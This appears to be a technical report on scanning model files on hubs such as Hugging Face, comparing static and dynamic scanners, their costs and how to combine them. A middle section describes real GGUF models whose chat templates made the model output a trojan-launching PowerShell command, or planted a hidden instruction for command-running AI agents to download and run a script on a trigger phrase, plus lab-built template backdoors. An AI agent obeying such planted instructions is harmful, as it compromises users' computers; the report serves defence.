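A printed message can't damage the host by itself, but someone may follow instructions in it. Printing still seems the most harmless of these actions, and Digregorio and colleagues count a file that only prints a message as benign.

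### Five malicious GGUF models

GGUF is a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers, using programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Ali and Case classify it, like safetensors, as a weights-only format. But a GGUF file also contains a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model reads.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, including 226,310 with GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. Malspark's own report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), notes that the number of people affected may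 be lower, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The word "victims" in the report's title is also an overstatement, since downloading one of these files does not infect a computer.

Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, contained a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) and Faisal give the sequence of events:

1. On 22 November, the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected to appear soon.
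2. On 22 and 24 November, it uploaded two language models advertised as "uncensored". Each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its last tensor. The chat templates were still harmless.
3. On 26 November, the account replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a command.
4. If a user copied the command into PowerShell, a Windows program for running commands, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

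The trojan gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could also steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who had downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan on disk, but not the template the attacker used to ask them to start it.

According to ThreatRoundup, the trojan also checks whether it is in a sandbox. This is consistent with what Digregorio and colleagues reported, because the check runs only after the user starts the trojan, not when the model loads. But at least one person who hides malware in model files is already using software that resists dynamic analysis.

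The other three models were identical. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, their template added an instruction, hidden from the user, for any AI agent that could run commands. The instruction was to download and run a script. Malspark did not recover everything the script would have fetched, so the attack's full effect is unknown.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an identical copy of one of the files was still available from Ollama that day, with 173 downloads.

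Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had already shown in the laboratory that chat templates could do this. They added hidden instructions to the templates of 18 models without changing any weights, and the models answered normally until a trigger phrase appeared. Düzgün found no earlier public report of a real attack that combined a template with a program hidden in the same file.

### Why the model's own run looks normal

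RE-MOAT has no allowlist for GGUF models, and ModelShield does not list GGUF as a supported format. Neither tool has been tested on this case, but the likely result is clear from how the format works.

To load the model, the program opens the GGUF file, reads the header and then reads the tensors from the locations listed there. The trojan lies outside those locations, so the loader never reads it. The program would take the same kinds of action when loading a clean copy of the model.

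During inference, the program applies the chat template and passes the resulting text to the model. The usual template engines for GGUF give the template no access to the operating system. The model then computes an answer. The answer contains a dangerous command, but the host only displays it as text. The model's process starts no other program and contacts no server.

The first suspicious action comes when the user runs the command in PowerShell, a separate program that the user started. ModelShield follows only the model's process and its descendants, and RE-MOAT stops recording at the end of the phase, so neither would record the trojan starting. A monitor covering the whole machine could detect the trojan, but its records would show that the command came from the user.

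The models aimed at AI agents raise a similar problem, because an ordinary inference test includes no agent to carry out the hidden instruction. A tester could connect the model to an agent and monitor both, but the test message would have to contain the trigger phrase, and the agent would have to follow the instruction. Useful agents also start programs and use the network, so a short allowlist that blocked these actions would block the agent's normal work too.

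Digregorio and colleagues try to detect attacks on the host and leave out attacks on a model's predictions. The GGUF attacks are both, because they change the model's answers in order to harm the host. Their first premise still holds, because the trojan must interact with the host to do any damage, but it does so outside the model's process. Monitoring that process for effects on the host reveals harm the process does itself, but not harm that a person or an agent does by acting on the model's output.

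### What a check of the file finds

A scanner can easily find the hidden trojan by comparing the file's actual length with the length calculated from its GGUF header, which gives the start of the tensor data and how far the last tensor extends. If the data begins at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 5,006,000,000 bytes long. If it is actually 5,017,470,000 bytes long, it contains 11,470,000 extra bytes.

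Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, looks for such extra bytes without running the model and can write a clean copy with the same weights. The safetensors loader rejects any file whose tensors do not fill it exactly.

This check doesn't need to recognise the hidden program. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file, and one of the two trojans was compressed. The extra length would still have been visible from the day of each upload, when the templates were harmless and reading them would have revealed nothing.

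Extra bytes may be left over from a faulty conversion, so they don't prove an attack. The check also misses anything hidden inside the expected length. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study in which researchers stored malware in a model's weights.

For the three models aimed at agents, the evidence was in the template. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions, and that the obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security. By its count, Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantized models (versions stored with less precise weights) in January 2026, but only about 2,600 of them included distinct chat templates, few enough for people to review by hand. Malspark examined 572,184 templates with a program, again without running any model.

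One review is not enough, because a repository's owner can change the template at any time. In the trojan campaign, a template that passed on 25 November would have failed the next day.

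## What each method costs, and how they are combined

A static scanner only has to read a file, while a dynamic scanner has to load the model and may also have to run it. Ali and Case timed both kinds of tool on virtual machines, each with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. The table gives the scan times in seconds per model. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine in ten models were scanned.

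| Tool | Type | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | Static | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| PickleScan | Static | 0.07 | 4.08 | 3.26 |
| ModelScan | Static | 2.33 | 4.46 | 3.44 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 2.45 | 11.05 | 5.60 |
| DynaHug | Dynamic, loading only | 3.54 | 19.98 | 9.55 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic, loading and inference | 12.34 | 35.47 | 17.79 |

ModelShield's median scan time is about five times ModelScan's and 176 times PickleScan's. But the total time for a large collection depends on the mean, and ModelShield's mean is only 5.5 times PickleScan's. This ratio is smaller because PickleScan finishes most files almost instantly but spends up to two minutes on a few others.

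The version of Fickling in this test could not read PyTorch archives. This may explain some of its speed, because a scanner finishes early when it cannot read a file.

### Scanning a whole hub

At a mean of 17.79 seconds per model, one ModelShield instance can process about 4,856 models a day. Malspark counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, so one instance would need about 674 days to process them all. The work is easy to divide among instances, and 23 of them would finish in a month.

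Keeping up with new models is easier. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 in late October 2026, and Malspark's figure a month later was about 80,000 higher. If the two counts cover the same repositories, the hub grew by somewhat fewer than 3,000 models a day, which one instance could handle. That instance would also need time to rescan existing models, because owners can change their files at any time.

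Protect AI reported in 2025 that Guardian had scanned four million models on Hugging Face in about six months, or roughly 22,000 a day. Counting only analysis time, five ModelShield instances could match that rate.

Ali and Case's estimates leave out several factors, including download time, which depends on the hub's network. At one gigabit per second, a 5 GB file takes 40 seconds to download, more than twice the average analysis time. A hub that scanned files in its own data centre would avoid much of this delay, but an outside scanner would not.

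ModelShield also skips files larger than 5 GB and stops examining a model after 300 seconds. Without those limits, the average would be higher. One trending model on Hugging Face in late October had 763 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 763 GB, far more than a machine with 16 GB of memory can load, even if the owner had split them into small files.

Running such a model at a reasonable speed would take several graphics cards, which Ali and Case don't list among their equipment. Scanning a large model statically is much easier, because the scanner can often skip the numbers and read only the parts that describe them.

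### Why the overhead grows with file size

Digregorio and colleagues measured how much RE-MOAT adds to a model's normal running time. They ran the frameworks on a laptop without a graphics card, using the models from which they had built the allowlists. Setup added 0.13 to 2.3 seconds, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added 0.001 to 3.2 seconds. These figures exclude the normal running time, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

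During loading, the tracing overhead grows roughly in proportion to the file's size, because RE-MOAT interrupts the process at each read call. A framework that reads in 1 MB pieces, for example, makes 100 read calls for a 100 MB file and 1,000 for a 1 GB file. The normal loading time grows too, and Digregorio and colleagues found that the overhead was a smaller share of the total for larger files.

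RE-MOAT's overhead during inference depends only weakly on the model's size. The weights are already in memory, and the additional arithmetic in a larger model needs no system calls, so RE-MOAT has little extra to intercept.

### Isolation and software

A dynamic scanner runs hostile code, so its operator has to protect the scanning machine and everything connected to it. A container starts quickly but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a payload escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Nambiar and colleagues ran a container inside a rented virtual machine. Ali and Case used virtual machines with no sensitive data on them, and limited each model's processor time, memory, open files and child processes.

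The operator also has to reset the environment between models. Otherwise one malicious file could change a library that the next model loads, and the scanner might flag the wrong file.

Matching each model with the software it needs is harder to automate. Missing packages left 12% of the files in RE-MOAT's Hugging Face survey without a verdict. At that rate, a hub that received 3,000 models a day would have no verdict on about 360 of them. It could install more packages, try other framework versions or publish the models with a notice that it could not run them. The first two options take machine time and engineering work, while the third leaves users to decide whether the models are safe.

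PickleBall also requires manual work. Nambiar and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they judged that specifying policies by hand would not scale to 25,000 models. This somewhat overstates the work, because one automatically derived policy serves every model of the same class, but someone still has to identify that class.

### Upkeep and review

Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs 10 minutes to 3 hours to check an action that is new to RE-MOAT, depending on how hard it is to trace through the framework's code. At that rate, checking the 27 distinct entries in the current lists takes 4.5 to 81 hours, not counting about 20 setup steps. The checking times, like the one or two working days for adding a framework, are the developers' own estimates for an analyst with at least three years' experience in machine learning and systems security, who may be hard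 to find.

DynaHug needs less expert judgement but more data. To set it up for a new task or a different machine, the operator has to collect traces from about 2,000 harmless models. At the mean time per model in the table, collecting them takes a little over five hours on one machine.

Static rules also need constant upkeep, but writing a denylist entry probably takes less time than checking an entry in RE-MOAT's lists. People then have to review the false alarms, which takes more work than the upkeep.

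If a hub received 2,700 models a day and used all four static scanners, which together wrongly flagged 5.6% of models in Ali and Case's check, it would get about 150 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to review, the hub would need 25 hours of labour a day, or about three full-time reviewers. Two working days spent on a new framework for RE-MOAT would be less labour than a single day of these reviews. Machine time is cheap by comparison, since one small virtual machine could run all 2,700 models in ModelShield.

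A hub that keeps a list of the callables in each file can also check them against a new denylist without opening the files again. Similarly, it can check stored system-call records against new patterns without running the models again. ModelShield takes 17.55 seconds on average to run a model, but only 0.25 seconds to match the record against its patterns. Checking stored records for 3.27 million models against a new pattern would take one instance about nine and a half days, compared with 674 days to run and match them all again. This doesn't help with a payload that failed to run the first time, because the record contains no trace of it.

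### A combined pipeline

Digregorio and colleagues expect practical systems to combine the methods. Static analysis would cheaply reject known attacks, restricted loaders would block particular dangerous mechanisms, and dynamic analysis would look for new attacks and those that begin after loading. A hub could arrange the stages like this:

1. **Static checks.** The hub identifies each file's format, opens its archives and looks for known malicious code. It also checks for extra bytes and reads any chat templates and Python files. It rejects a file only on strong evidence, such as a pickle that passes a command to the operating system. Weaker warnings stay attached to the file as it moves on.
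2. **Restricted loading.** The hub tests whether a PyTorch file loads with only the callables that PyTorch approves. A file that passes, and comes with no code of its own, can skip the next stage.
3. **Isolated execution.** The hub loads and runs the remaining models, including SavedModel graphs and models with custom code. A forbidden action leads to rejection. A crash, a missing package or a time limit leads to a result of "not checked".
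4. **Monitoring in use.** The user's machine enforces a list of permitted actions while the model does its real work, and stops the process at the first violation.

The second stage could save a lot of time. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories contained a file that PyTorch's restricted loader would block. Running ModelShield on 100,000 pickle-only repositories would take about 494 machine-hours. Running ModelScan on them would take 96 hours, and listing their callables with a tool as fast as Fickling would take about six. If 15,400 failed the second stage, running ModelShield on those would take another 76 hours. The three stages would take about 178 hours in total, a little over a third of the time needed to run ModelShield on every repository.

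This saving depends on PyTorch's list being safe. If someone found a harmful combination of approved callables, files that used it would skip the stage most likely to reveal it. The hub could run a random sample of the approved files. Because machine time costs less than review, the hub could also run all the small files and use the shortcut only for large ones.

Restricted loading is also useful on the user's machine, but the hub can't enforce it there. Nambiar and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the loading instructions to tell the user to switch it off.

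The fourth stage, which can catch payloads that no test triggered, has the most demanding requirements. A false alarm during use interrupts someone's work, rather than just taking up some of a reviewer's time as it would in a scan. RE-MOAT does not yet have a list for training, so its lists could not cover users who train a downloaded model further.

Monitoring tools such as Falco and Sysdig watch for suspicious system activity, but they don't distinguish between a model's loading and inference. A team that adapted them would still have to maintain the monitor. Fournier's *Hardening eBPF for runtime security* draws on five years of running such a product at Datadog. Some of its monitoring hooks failed silently, and some programs worked on one version of the Linux kernel and broke on another. A hub can choose one kernel for all its scanning machines, but a monitor for users has to work on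 whichever kernels they have.

### How the rule for combining verdicts changes the errors

A hub that uses two scanners could reject a file if either flags it, or only if both do. The ranges below give an idea of the difference on the PickleBall dataset, which has 252 benign and 84 malicious files. They are based on each tool's own errors, and they can't be narrowed to single figures because Ali and Case don't list which malicious files both tools missed, apart from one that contained no payload.

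| Rule | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan alone | 16 | 5 |
| ModelShield alone | 0 | 37 |
| Either tool flags the file | 16 | 1 to 5 |
| Both tools flag the file | 0 | 37 to 41 |

The "either" rule keeps every false alarm from both tools and misses only what both miss. The "both" rule keeps only the false alarms the tools share, but it misses anything that either tool misses. On this dataset, neither rule removes PickleScan's false alarms without also missing what ModelShield misses.

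The order of the scanners doesn't affect these errors as long as the rule stays the same. It does affect machine time, because a file rejected at the first stage doesn't need a second scan. A hub can easily adopt the "both" rule by mistake if it saves most of the machine time by running ModelShield only on files that PickleScan has flagged. An attack with an unlisted callable would then never reach the dynamic scanner, even though catching such attacks is the main reason to have one.

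A more careful rule treats a clean run as evidence against only some static warnings. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, letting a clean run cancel every static warning would have removed most or all of the 557 false alarms, but also let through the three attacks that ModelShield missed.

If a crash counted as "not checked", the two models that crashed the framework would have stayed in the review queue. RE-MOAT's stricter approach to file access would probably have flagged the third, which only read a sensitive file. Harmless models that failed to run would stay in the queue too. If 12% of the 557 failed, reviewers would have about 70 false alarms to examine instead of 557.

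A clean dynamic run should override a static scanner's warning only if the run could have tested that warning. If the scanner finds a Windows command in a pickle, a clean run on Linux gives almost no evidence of what the file would do on Windows. A clean run also doesn't test a warning about extra bytes at the end of a GGUF file, because the loader never reads them.

### Did static information help DynaHug?

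Nambiar and colleagues tested whether adding static information would improve DynaHug. They trained a static version on the instructions in each pickle, a dynamic version on system calls, and a hybrid version on both. The static version flagged every file as malicious, including all 2,025 harmless ones. The hybrid version raised one false alarm and missed 14 malicious files, the same total number of errors as the dynamic version.

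This need not contradict Ali and Case's conclusion that reliable detection requires both kinds of scanner, because the two studies combined different things. The hybrid version of DynaHug is a single classifier that learns from a longer list of numbers and gives one verdict. Ali and Case recommend running separate scanners, each of which can flag a file by itself. A static rule can recognise a call to `exec` in one file even if counts of pickle instructions do not help distinguish harmless models from malicious ones.

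DynaHug's test was also unlikely to show much benefit from adding static information. Nambiar and colleagues had checked that the payloads they injected worked, so the test contained few of the dormant or broken payloads that only a static scanner can find. The dynamic version made only 15 errors in 4,050 files, which left few for static information to correct.

Their other results suggest that a separate static scanner might have helped slightly. PickleScan raised no false alarms on the same 2,025 harmless files, so adding it to DynaHug under the "either" rule would have produced no new ones, and it might have caught some of the 14 missed attacks. The better-supported conclusion is that static and dynamic tools should give separate verdicts, particularly when attacks may include payloads that don't run during a test.

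Separate tools can also improve each other. *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed* (Ravia, 2025) describes a commercial scanner that runs models in a sandbox. When the sandbox catches an attack that uses a function missing from the company's static denylist, the developers can add that function, so the static scanner will catch it next time without running the model. In another example, the static scanner could report only that a Keras model had a Lambda layer, while the sandbox showed the layer trying to run system commands. Ravia works for the company that developed the scanner and gives examples but no error rates.

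### Who runs models today

Researchers and security companies still do most of the dynamic scanning of model files. The scanners described in Hugging Face's documentation read files instead of running them, as do the specialised tools that VirusTotal (2025) announced. VirusTotal is also developing Code Insight, which uses language models to explain what code does. No major hub appears to advertise that it runs every upload in isolation.

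Ali and Case have shown that an outside group can do some of this work. In their extended scan of Hugging Face, ModelShield caught one piece of real malware within an hour of upload and another within three hours. Hugging Face disabled the second after they reported it. In the earlier reverse shell case, Hugging Face removed the model within two days, and Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server, also took action. An outside scanner can warn a hub quickly, but people can still download the model until the hub responds.

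ModelShield's code is public, and Digregorio and colleagues plan to release RE-MOAT's after peer review. People who want to examine a model themselves can also use Dyana, an open-source tool from the security company Dreadnode. According to Dreadnode's *Overview*, Dyana loads and runs files in a Docker container and records their activity with Tracee, an open-source monitoring program. Dyana reports file access, network requests, graphics memory use and other security-relevant events. The container is offline by default, so a payload can't send anything out, but it also can't download a second stage.

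Dyana has separate loaders for different kinds of file. Dreadnode's *Loaders* describes one for models that work with Hugging Face's transformers library. The user gives it the model's location and an example sentence, and can list extra packages for the container to install, which helps when software is missing. A low-memory option sets up the model without loading its weights. This makes large models easier to examine, but a payload in the weights file would presumably not run.

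Dreadnode lists only Python and Docker as requirements for Dyana, and a graphics card is optional. Dyana is a profiling tool, so the user has to decide which recorded events are normal for the model. RE-MOAT's allowlists contain similar information for three frameworks, but someone would have to translate them into the events that Tracee records.
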